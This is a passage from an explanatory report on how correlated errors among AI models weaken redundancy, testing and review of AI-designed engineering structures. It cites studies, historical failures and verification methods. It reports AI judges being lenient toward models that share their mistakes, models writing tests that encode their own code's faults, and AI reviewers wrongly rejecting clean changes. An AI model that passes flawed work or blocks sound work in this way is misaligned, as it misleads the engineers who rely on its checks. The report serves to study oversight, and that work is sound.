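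Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is worrying for safety because redundant systems are meant to help in extreme conditions. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's values were arranged. An engineer who saw only the test results might have mistaken this for many separate faults.

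Contest problems have precise specifications and a single correct answer, so Nogueira and colleagues regard them as a best case for independence. But the study left out the largest models, and stronger models had failures less like those of other models, so the 0.44 figure may be too low for a careful mix of newer models.

### Correlated errors on quizzes and mathematics

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied question answering in over 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models guessing at random among them would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when their providers and architectures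 differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. The simplest form of the measure is

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

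If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

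Goel and colleagues also tested language models as judges, asking them to mark written answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). An AI reviewer from a different company may therefore still be too lenient towards a design if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that produced it.

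These findings seem to conflict with those of Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had more distinctive failures. The tasks and measures differ, and 12 models is a small sample. It remains unclear whether better models will share more or fewer mistakes when they write programs or design parts.

Pairwise comparisons also miss some patterns of shared failure. Suppose engineers test two sets of three designs, labelled A, B and C in each set, under four equally likely conditions.

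| Condition | Designs that fail in set 1 | Designs that fail in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both sets, each design fails in half the conditions and each pair fails together in a quarter, the rate expected if they failed independently, so no statistic about pairs can distinguish the two sets. But all the designs in set 1 fail together in a quarter of the conditions, which never happens in set 2.

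Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model is wrong on the same problem. Across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. When every model is wrong, voting or otherwise choosing among their answers cannot help. The count is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. But Chen found a similar pattern on hard programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63.

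Question format made a large difference. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions when they were multiple-choice. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With enough models, at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all models share. Engineering design is closer to the written form, because designers don't choose from a short list known to include a sound design.

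Chen also found that majority voting among three models usually did worse than the best of the three, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar quality, voting across three different models beat voting across three answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. By the formula for independent checks, three different models are equivalent to 1.6 independent checks, and three repeated answers are equivalent to 1.2.

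### From programs to physical designs

None of these experiments involved a physical product, but the Eckhardt-Lee model is not limited to software. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same mathematics to hardware, with the operating environment in place of the input. Whenever components are more likely to fail in some environments than in others, redundancy gives less protection than it would if the components failed independently.

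If the two mooring lines in the earlier example failed independently, both would break in the same year only once in a million years. But suppose they break only in a storm that occurs once a century, when each has a 10% chance of breaking. Each line still breaks once in 1,000 years on average, but both now break together once in 10,000 years. For a platform that cannot survive losing two lines, this pair alone would use up the whole failure target of 10⁻⁴ a year.

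There is also some evidence that language models share mistakes in mechanical modelling. When Gerstmayr and colleagues asked models to stand a table on the ground, many left out half the thickness of the tabletop. This resembles the circumcircle mistake, in which a familiar formula is almost right for the problem.

A steel part usually has spare strength, so it can tolerate small design errors that would make most programs give wrong answers. Two brackets with a safety factor of 2 will both hold even if the AI systems that designed them both underestimated the load by 5%. The percentages from code and quizzes are therefore a poor guide to how often two finished structures would fail together. They are more relevant to large errors, such as a missing support or a wrong unit, and to designs that an optimiser has trimmed to a small margin.

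Voting is also harder to apply to hull designs. A developer builds only one hull, and two sound hulls can have quite different shapes, so there is no majority answer to take. Engineers can instead compare several models' predictions for the same hull, such as its maximum tilt in a given storm. This exposes mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes the models share or errors in the specification they all received.

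AI reviewers are probably the closest parallel to the experiments, because reviewing a design means answering questions about it. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors, and half of those are errors that every reviewer would miss. Three reviewers would then all overlook about 1 serious error in 20, compared with 1 in 1,000 if their misses were independent. Adding a hundred more reviewers of the same kind would barely lower the 1 in 20 rate.

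## Why tests miss errors in the assumptions they share with the design

AI reviewers of the same kind may overlook the same errors because they make similar mistakes. But even very different reviewers will approve a faulty design if they all check it against the same mistaken design basis. Suppose the site data give 12 metres as the highest wave a floating foundation will meet, but waves there can reach 16. Without making any mistakes in their own work, the designer sizes the hull for 12 metres, the tester simulates 12-metre waves, and the reviewer confirms that the hull survives them.

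### The argument and its exceptions

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers derive the tests, and the oracle that judges the results, from the design basis.
2. Such tests detect only departures from the design basis.
3. A design that faithfully follows a mistaken basis therefore passes.

The first premise holds for most verification, such as comparing computed stresses with allowable ones. It is weaker for stress tests that go past the design basis. An engineer who increases the wave height until the platform capsizes learns that it fails at 15 metres, regardless of the site data. Someone still has to decide whether 15-metre waves matter, and they can fall back on the design basis to do so, as many countries did when they dismissed larger floods in the European nuclear stress tests.

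The second premise is too strong, because real water and steel do not follow the designer's equations. If a simulator underestimates the force of a breaking wave, a scale model in a wave basin can reveal the error. But the basin's staff take the wave height from the site data, so if that height is too low, the test will not reveal it.

An unexpected result can also expose an error that nobody was looking for. In Tan's study of a wing spar, the rule for judging stress excluded a zone near the clamped root, where Tan expected an unreliable local peak. The highest remaining stress in the flange was at the other end, at the corner where the load enters the spar, which the rule did not account for. On a finer simulation grid, this stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, far more than the 5% change allowed between grids. It therefore did not pass, although it was only 53% of the allowable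 value.

A test can catch an error in the design basis only if some part of it does not depend on the mistaken assumption. Even then, someone has to act on the result.

### Four places where the design and its tests share assumptions

The table gives an invented mistake in each part of a floating foundation's design basis.

| Part of the basis | Mistaken assumption | Test the platform still passes | Evidence that could reveal the mistake |
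|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No vessel ties up to the platform in rough weather | Every storm on the load list, with no vessel alongside | Maintenance crews' account of how they work |
| Loads | The highest wave is 12 metres | A 12-metre wave, simulated or in a basin | A longer wave record |
| Physical model | Waves never break against the columns | The same storm in a second simulator with the same wave equations | Breaking waves in a basin |
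| Acceptance criterion | All equipment works at tilts of up to 10 degrees | A storm that tilts the platform by 9 degrees | A cooling pump running on a tilted stand |

Mistakes in the requirements are especially hard to find by measurement, because instruments can't detect a need that nobody wrote down. The British study of control-system incidents suggests that such mistakes are also common.

An automated design loop can turn a small clerical error into an assumption shared by the design and its tests. In the earlier wall bracket example, the program that shaped the bracket and the program that checked it read the same load file, so the check could not catch the wrong unit in that file.

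### A sound checker for an incomplete rule

Before a program can check a requirement, someone has to turn the requirement into a precise rule. A checker is sound if it accepts only designs that satisfy the rule. Engineers can use tests as evidence that a checker is sound, and sometimes they can prove it. Tan ran the spar's geometry checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject, and it gave the expected result on all of them.

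Those 32 cases are no evidence that the rule expresses everything the requirement means. There is generally no way to prove that a rule is faithful to a requirement written in ordinary language. According to Tan, the person who drafts the rule may misread an ambiguous regulation, leave out an unwritten convention, copy a threshold wrongly or cover less than intended.

Suppose an owner requires a platform to "remain stable in a storm", and an engineer writes this as a rule that the platform must never tilt more than 10 degrees. A sound checker would accept a platform that swings to 9.9 degrees four times a minute, because it satisfies the rule, even though its crew could not stand up and its power cable might soon wear through.

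A rule can also depend on facts about the surroundings that it does not mention. Tan takes this point from the software researchers Zave and Jackson. A rule that pumps must start when a sensor reads 5 degrees keeps the platform level only if the reading matches the real tilt. A test that feeds the reading directly to the pumps would not check whether it matches.

Tan's framework shows what an unfaithful rule costs. With a sound checker, the change in the share of work that meets the real requirement, compared with engineers working without AI, is

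change = a × (q − γ)

Here a is the share of cases in which the checker accepts the AI's design, q is the share of those cases that engineers would have got wrong, and γ is the share of accepted designs that satisfy the rule but not the requirement. The formula assumes that rejected cases turn out as well as they would have without AI. If the checker accepts 90% of designs, engineers would have got 2% of those cases wrong and γ is 3%, then using AI lowers the success rate by 0.9 percentage points. This happens even though the checker applies the rule correctly every time, so improving the checker would not help.

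Dividing the checks between a program and a person can increase γ. If the program checks the formal rules and an engineer reviews only what those rules are known to leave out, nobody checks the parts of the requirement that the rules leave out without anyone having noticed.

### How much a small doubt about the basis adds

Suppose calculations and tests show that a platform fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year, provided its design basis is right. Engineers think there is a 1% chance that the basis is seriously wrong, in which case the platform fails with a probability of 10⁻² a year. The overall probability is

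0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 100 times the calculated figure and narrowly misses the 10⁻⁴ target proposed for floating structures. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the basis is wrong.

| Change | Chance the basis is wrong | Yearly failure probability if right | If wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Show that the platform is 1,000 times safer within the basis | 1% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
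| Find evidence that halves the doubt about the basis | 0.5% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Add strength that helps even if the basis is wrong | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Making the platform 1,000 times safer within the basis lowers the overall probability of failure by only about 1%. More tests of this kind also do not reduce the doubt about the basis if the platform would pass them whether or not the basis is right. Experience at sea is evidence, but it accumulates slowly. After 25 years without a failure, the chance that the basis is wrong falls only from 1% to about 0.78%.

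Engineers cannot measure the 1% directly and have to judge it. The conclusion does not depend on the exact value, because even a doubt of 0.1% would make the overall probability 11 times the calculated one. The overall probability is an average over two possibilities, since the platform's actual failure rate in this example is either one in a million or one in a hundred a year, and engineers don't know which.

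### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

Regulators licensed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres. The figure came from the highest wave observed at a port about 40 kilometres to the south after the Chilean earthquake of 1960, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). In 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. The plant's operator, TEPCO, used it to raise the figure to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1. The tsunami of March 2011 exceeded 15 metres.

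The shared assumption was that well-documented tsunamis show how high future ones can be. The engineers' method used past tsunamis that had left reliable traces and ignored prehistoric ones without records. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, found that power companies had been improperly involved in developing the method and that the nuclear regulator had accepted it as a standard without examining its validity. The operator and the regulator therefore relied on the same estimate, and showing that the plant could withstand a 6.1-metre wave would not have revealed any error in that estimate.

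If a design and its tests both rely on the local earthquake record, calculating the effect of an earthquake missing from that record could reveal an error they share. TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, did this in 2008. It took a model of a tsunami source about 200 kilometres to the north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and obtained waves of more than 15 metres. A separate model, of a tsunami in the year 869, gave more than 9 metres. TEPCO took no concrete protective measures, because it regarded the 15-metre result as hypothetical and the model behind the 9-metre result as unfinished. The regulator later received TEPCO's calculations of possible wave heights and did not ask for specific measures either.

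Fukushima therefore only partly supports the argument. Checks that assumed the design basis was correct could not find the error in it. A calculation that did not make this assumption found the error, but the people responsible did not change the design basis. NAIIC reports that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

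The flood also disabled the plant's backups together. The earthquake had already cut the external power supply, and the water then reached the diesel generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Planners had assumed that direct-current power would remain available in a blackout, but the plant lost that too.

### The Comet's strengthened test cabin

In May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It flew so high that the air pressure in its cabin was about 8.25 pounds per square inch greater than the pressure outside. British rules required a cabin to withstand a third more than this working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin at twice the working pressure.

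According to the court of inquiry's report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, shared the belief that a cabin that survived twice the working pressure would not fail from fatigue. In 1953, as new requirements were being drafted, de Havilland tested for fatigue directly by repeatedly pressurising the front section of a test cabin. The section lasted 18,000 cycles before its skin cracked at the corner of a window. The aircraft's planned life was 10,000 flights, so the margin seemed ample.

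But de Havilland had previously subjected the same section to twice the working pressure. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this overload made the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, more resistant to fatigue. Aircraft in service had never undergone such an overload. In early 1954, two of them broke up over the Mediterranean after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, killing all 56 people on board.

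Investigators then took a Comet that had been in service, put its cabin in a water tank and varied the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin failed after about 3,060 real and simulated flights, roughly a sixth of what the test section had withstood. A fatigue test on an unused production cabin would have exposed the error before the accidents. From July 1956, British rules required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

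The Comet shows that a physical test can depend on the same assumptions as the design. The engineers did not need a theory to find when the metal in their specimen would crack, but they assumed that this metal was like the metal in the aircraft. According to the court's report, "every test is to some extent a compromise", since a laboratory can seldom reproduce service conditions completely.

The same assumption limited the response to the first Mediterranean crash. De Havilland modified the Comet to guard against every cause anyone had suggested, including fatigue in the wings, but nobody had suggested fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the second aircraft crashed 16 days later.

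### Pilot response and the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, killing everyone on board. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard.

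Boeing's hazard assessments assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS action and respond correctly. This assumption affects the acceptance criterion, because a failure that pilots can easily correct is rated less severe and is therefore allowed to happen more often. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that, according to NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, the crews did not react as Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, had assumed. The NTSB also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on what happens when several alerts go off together.

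A simulator session in which ordinary crews faced the faulty sensor and every alert it set off would have exposed the problem. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," said the NTSB's Dana Schulze (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Testing MCAS alone would leave out the competing warnings that make it hard to identify the right response. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB wanted tests with all possible alerts before the MAX returned to service.

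Besides the shared assumption, MCAS had a fault that ordinary verification is meant to catch. The House Transportation Committee's final report has a section titled "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements".

### When one model writes the specification, design and tests

When a language model writes both a program and its tests, both may contain the same mistake. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often such tests detect faults. They had five language models write programs for tasks from three public benchmarks and kept only the faulty programs. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct reference program passed it.

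Tests from the new conversations detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests from the same conversation. All five models did better without access to the program. In a separate comparison, giving a model the task description as well as the program raised its detection rate by only about 2 percentage points, which suggests that it relied mainly on the program. Asking models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not eliminate the difference.

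The usual measures of thorough testing did not reveal the problem. Tests under both methods ran at least 95% of the programs' lines on average. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently but detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the tests' expected outputs. A test can trigger a fault and still pass if its expected output contains the same mistake.

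*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which faulty code leads a model to write tests that require the faulty behaviour. It adds that the share of faulty code a test suite runs does not necessarily indicate whether it will detect the fault.

The low detection rates partly reflect how Konstantinou and colleagues chose the programs. They excluded those that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and kept the hardest fault for each task. The difference of 11 percentage points is therefore more informative than either rate. The tasks were also short Python problems, far simpler than a turbine controller. Using a new conversation is still an easy precaution, but it removes only the influence of the code. A model that misunderstood the task description when writing the code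 may misunderstand it again when writing the tests.

Tests that people wrote for other purposes can still miss errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced developers' changes to open-source projects with changes written by language models and ran the projects' own tests. It also inspected all 212 changes by hand and concluded that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

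In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, the task descriptions came from the benchmarks. The risk is greater when a model also writes the specification. Suppose the specification omits the possibility that a turbine loses its grid connection while the rotor is at full speed. The controller does not handle this case and no test includes it, so every test passes.

The tianpan.co blog post *Spec, Code, Tests, One Author* argues that such omissions are more dangerous than wrong tests, because a reviewer may notice a strange expected answer but has nothing to notice when a case is missing. This is plausible, but the post offers no measurements. It also suggests that one model's errors in the spec, code and tests are almost perfectly correlated. That seems too strong, since even the same-conversation tests caught about 14% of some fairly difficult faults.

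People can avoid part of this problem by supplying the requirements for an AI-designed structure themselves, as they did for the 20-megawatt floating foundation. The AI system could still misread a requirement, but it could not quietly omit one from the documents that outside reviewers used.

### One flaw across an industry

A shared mistake matters more when many plants use the same design, or when one AI model produces most of an industry's designs. If 1,000 plants have separate designs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, the expected number of flawed plants is one. If all 1,000 share one design with a 0.1% chance of such a flaw, the expected number is the same, but there is a 0.1% chance that every plant has the flaw.

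| | Independent designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed plants | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no plant is flawed | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 1 to 10 flawed plants | 63% | 0 |
| Chance of more than 10 flawed plants | About 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are flawed | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

The expected number of flawed plants is the same, and sharing a design makes it more likely that no plant is flawed. But if the shared design does have a flaw, all 1,000 plants have it. A country can usually shut one power plant for repairs without much trouble, but it may not be able to replace the output of 1,000 or find enough engineers to repair them all quickly.

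A regulator that assesses one plant at a time would not see this difference, because each plant has a 0.1% chance of a flaw in both cases. Giving the plants different shapes does not necessarily make their flaws independent. If a model repeatedly omits the same load, it can leave the same weakness in 1,000 hulls with different shapes.

Sharing a design also has advantages. Engineers can test one design much more thoroughly than 1,000, and they can apply one repair everywhere. They may also discover a shared flaw sooner. If each flawed plant has a 1% chance of failing in a year, 1,000 such plants produce about ten failures a year, so the first comes after about five weeks on average. If the 1,000 plants had separate designs and only one was flawed, that plant would run for about 100 years on average before failing. If the first failure is minor and engineers find the cause quickly, they can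 repair the other plants in time.

That advantage disappears when the flaw stays hidden until many plants fail together. A weld that cracks after 15 years gives no warning in year one, and plants built at about the same time would reach the danger point together. A common trigger can cause failures much faster. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers within 78 minutes in July 2024. An AI-designed controller installed in 1,000 plants could fail in a similar way if an unusual power grid disturbance reached all of them at once.

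A shared method of estimating hazards can put several sites at risk even when their designs differ. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers wrote its tsunami method for nuclear plants throughout Japan. An International Atomic Energy Agency team later found that "the tsunami hazard for several sites was underestimated", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (2011).

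Even if a shared flaw is discovered before the next accident, it can still cause major disruption. After the second Mediterranean crash, the British authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate and grounded the whole fleet. It was four years before a redesigned Comet carried airline passengers again. Airlines could use other aircraft in the meantime. But if most of an industry relies on one flawed design, operators may have to choose between a widespread shutdown and running plants they know are unsafe.

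## Making evaluation independent of the design and deciding on release

Withdrawing a flawed design from service is expensive, so engineers should try to find flaws before release. They can list the assumptions that a design shares with its tests and, for each one, identify evidence that would differ if the assumption were wrong. For example, if the design and its tests assume the same wave height, a second simulation using that height would not reveal an error in it, but measurements from a buoy at the site might.

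### Six ways to break a shared assumption

The table applies this question to six measures for the floating foundation and its turbine.

| Measure | Shared assumption it breaks | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing specimens to destruction | The simulator has the right physics and material data | Specimens and laboratory time | Errors in the assumed loads |
| Measuring the loads separately | The site data are right | Years of readings | Events too rare to appear in the record |
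| A second solver built on other methods | The first program solves its equations correctly | Modelling the hull twice | Physics that both solvers omit |
| Reviewers who write their own requirements | The designer understood the task | Reviewers' time and false alarms | Needs missing from the owner's request |
| Machine-checked proof | The tested cases represent all the others | Stating the property and the program in a form the checker accepts | A property that misses part of the requirement |
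| A simple guard or backup | The main design works | Extra equipment and needless shutdowns | Failures the guard cannot stop |

When engineers load a specimen until it breaks, they can compare both the load and the kind of failure with the simulator's prediction. If the predicted buckling load of a column is 20 meganewtons and it buckles at 15, the simulator is wrong about that column. The 20-megawatt foundation contains about 5,100 tonnes of steel, so engineers won't test a full-size one to failure. They can instead break sample joints and put a small model in a wave basin. In a 1:50 model, the waves and the model's motion are about seven times faster, so a three-hour storm takes 25 minutes. But the water's viscosity doesn't scale down with the model, which distorts the drag, and a 60-millimetre plate would have to be 1.2 millimetres thick, too thin to reproduce its welds. A single specimen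 may also be unusually strong. If the strength of a joint has a standard deviation of 10%, about one specimen in six will be more than 10% stronger than the average.

Automated processes still need such tests. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-assisted process that produces new car designs and test cases when requirements change, but they expect that final validation may still need real components and whole vehicles.

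A developer can check the loads by mooring a buoy at the site. Two years of readings have only a 4% chance of including the 50-year wave, but they can reveal whether the wave model behind the site data is biased in ordinary storms. If the model gives 6 metres where the buoy records 7, its extreme values are suspect too. Buying a second set of wave data is quicker, but it adds little if both sets come from the same wind records. For the rarest events, engineers may need evidence from before instrumental records began, such as the traces of prehistoric tsunamis that the Japanese method ignored.

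Checking a simulation against a second solver mainly exposes programming and numerical errors. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) had AI agents follow a written guide to the equations and write simulations of a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Three of these simulations differed from a model in the commercial package COMSOL by an average of 0.7% of the peak current, even though COMSOL divides up the problem differently. Large programming errors are therefore unlikely. The agreement is weaker evidence that the physics is right, because the simulations and the COMSOL model used equivalent equations and the same parameters.

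An earlier version of the guide contained two conflicting formulas for how fast dissolved substances spread, which differed by a factor of 3.54. None of the agents mentioned the conflict until one, told to compare two simulations that gave different currents, traced the difference to the formulas. If both simulations had used the wrong formula, the comparison would not have revealed the error. For the floating foundation, the second group should therefore choose its own wave equations as well as its own software. The reference answers also need to come from a separate source. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) points out that checking a reference program against expected answers it generated always gives perfect agreement.

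Reviewers find more when they work out the answer before seeing someone else's. *VADE* (2026) compares two kinds of AI reviewer on analyses in finance and law. The first kind derived its own answer from the evidence alone, and comparing its answers with the original analyses exposed 133 defects. The second kind received both the evidence and the original analysis. It found 57% of those defects and missed 32% entirely, and most of the missed ones affected the main conclusion. The comparison favours the first kind because it includes only defects that the first kind caught.

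A reviewer of the foundation could likewise start with the owner's request and write a separate list of requirements before looking at the design. For products that contain machine learning, the National Academies suggest having several teams derive the requirements independently, and treat good agreement between the teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. The same method would suit an AI-designed hull.

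Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested a similar arrangement on three small programs, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and its tests. In a new conversation, the same model wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the program. The original tests detected 85% of 46 planted faults, and the new ones detected 95%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the new tests instead, they detected only 85%. This result fits poorly with the evidence for mixing models, but the study tried only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester.

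In that experiment, only 0.7% of the better reviewer's tests were wrong, but the false alarms they caused would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs if every test had to pass. Reviewers working from the specification also helped before any test ran, by raising at least one question about what it meant in 91% of runs.

Human reviewers are slower, but they may know things that aren't in any document. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), an AI-assisted study of a particle detector design, describes a physicist correcting the AI's factor-of-two error and a circular argument. For the foundation, a maintenance worker could tell reviewers that boats tie up to platforms in rough weather, which the owner's request and the site data might both omit.

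A machine-checked proof covers every input rather than a sample. Suppose a turbine's blades must never turn faster than 7 degrees a second. Engineers express this as a mathematical statement about the controller's code, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a program checks each step. The author need not be reliable, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. But the proof would still be valid if the safe limit were really 5 degrees a second, and it cannot rule out a stuck motor. Similarly, a proof about a hull covers only the equations that model it, and the actual steel may behave differently.

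*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a related method in which a language model writes a restricted form of Java and established tools check the code's behaviour against an engineer's specification. The study presents the result as evidence towards certification, which also requires validated requirements, independence, qualified tools and version control.

A guard limits the damage when all these checks have missed an error. Bloomfield and Rushby, cited by Tan, argue that if engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, the surrounding system should compensate, for example with a thoroughly checked guard or a different backup. On the turbine, a separate tilt switch with its own battery could turn the blades out of the wind when the tilt reaches 8 degrees. Such a guard should be simple enough to test far more thoroughly than the controller. If it reads three sensors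 with ten levels each, it has only 1,000 input combinations.

Suppose the controller causes a dangerous swing once in 100 years and the guard fails in 1 of 1,000 such swings. If the two are independent, a swing goes unchecked once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that in 1% of swings, the platform tips too quickly for the guard to help, even when it works perfectly. The yearly rate rises to

0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

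This is 11 times higher and just above the target for a floating structure. Making the guard's parts more reliable would barely help. Engineers would gain more by finding out which swings the guard cannot stop, or by making it act earlier, though acting earlier would cause more needless shutdowns.

The backup for a hull is physical, such as an extra watertight compartment or a spare mooring line, because a switch cannot hold a cracked column together. A separate team should size the backup using loads it has derived itself. Otherwise, an error in the wave height could cause both the hull and its backup to fail.

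### Measuring how much the tests catch

Engineers can plant known defects to measure how well a whole test programme finds faults, just as they can for a search algorithm. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for tests of AI-designed computer chips that run language models. These chips store intermediate results. A wrong stored value may leave the current output correct but spoil a later one, so a short test of the outputs can miss it. The AI agents designing the chips could use a set of public tests as they worked. A hidden evaluator then tested the finished designs with new inputs, resets and memory delays.

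The public tests rejected 3 of the 48 designs with planted defects, and the full evaluator rejected 43. The full evaluator also accepted every correct design in the trial. If an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a design has a similar defect, passing the public tests lowers that chance only to 48%, while passing the full evaluator lowers it to about 9%.

Yet when Wang, Li and colleagues took 69 designs made by AI agents and accepted by the evaluator, and retested them under new conditions, 45 failed. The evaluator's 90% score does not measure how many accepted designs are correct. Any defects in those designs were ones the evaluator had already missed. They were also hard to trigger, since only 85 of the 2,208 new test sequences failed, mostly when the memory was slow or the chip had been reset after use. A developer should therefore hold back some test conditions until the design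 has passed all other tests.

A planted-defect trial also needs sound designs as controls, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a trial with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes, in which the full set of checks stopped 64 of the defects. The several language models compared for the final review caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes.

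Someone has to check those false alarms before counting them, because most of the objections to clean changes in the astrophysics trial were about real weaknesses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes the same problem in its own scoring, which penalizes a reviewer for finding a genuine defect that nobody planted.

Some of the planted errors should be in the design basis. Castro and colleagues put one error into each of four copies of their guide and had AI agents build simulations from them. The agents corrected two errors without help and a third after a hint. The fourth error was a correction for porous material that was left out throughout the guide. The simulation ran normally, and fitting it to experimental data hid the mistake. The finished model matched the measured currents, but one fitted constant was 41% lower than in the other builds.

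An engineer could give the foundation's reviewers a copy of the site data with a plausible but wrong wave height. If none of them questions it, the review offers little protection against that kind of error, however many planted cracks they find.

Comparing two teams gives an estimate of real defects without planting any. Suppose one team finds 20 defects in the foundation, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch half of all defects. Its own 15 should then be half the total:

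estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them, the teams found 25 different defects, so about five remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the use of this method for software inspections to Eick and colleagues, and gives a version adjusted for small numbers:

(20 + 1)(15 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.5

Even if the method's assumptions hold, the standard error is about 3.4 defects, so the number remaining could easily be two or eight. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

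The estimate is too low when both teams tend to miss the same defects. Suppose the foundation has another 30 defects that follow from a mistaken wave height that neither team questions. The teams still find 20 and 15 defects, with 10 in common, so the estimate remains 30, but the true total is 60.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the estimate is also too low when some defects are merely harder to find than others. A defect that one inspector has found is then probably an easy one, so the other inspector is likely to find it too. In this example, each team independently finds 80% of the easy defects and 10% of the hard ones.

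| Defects | Actual number | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Hard | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 13 |

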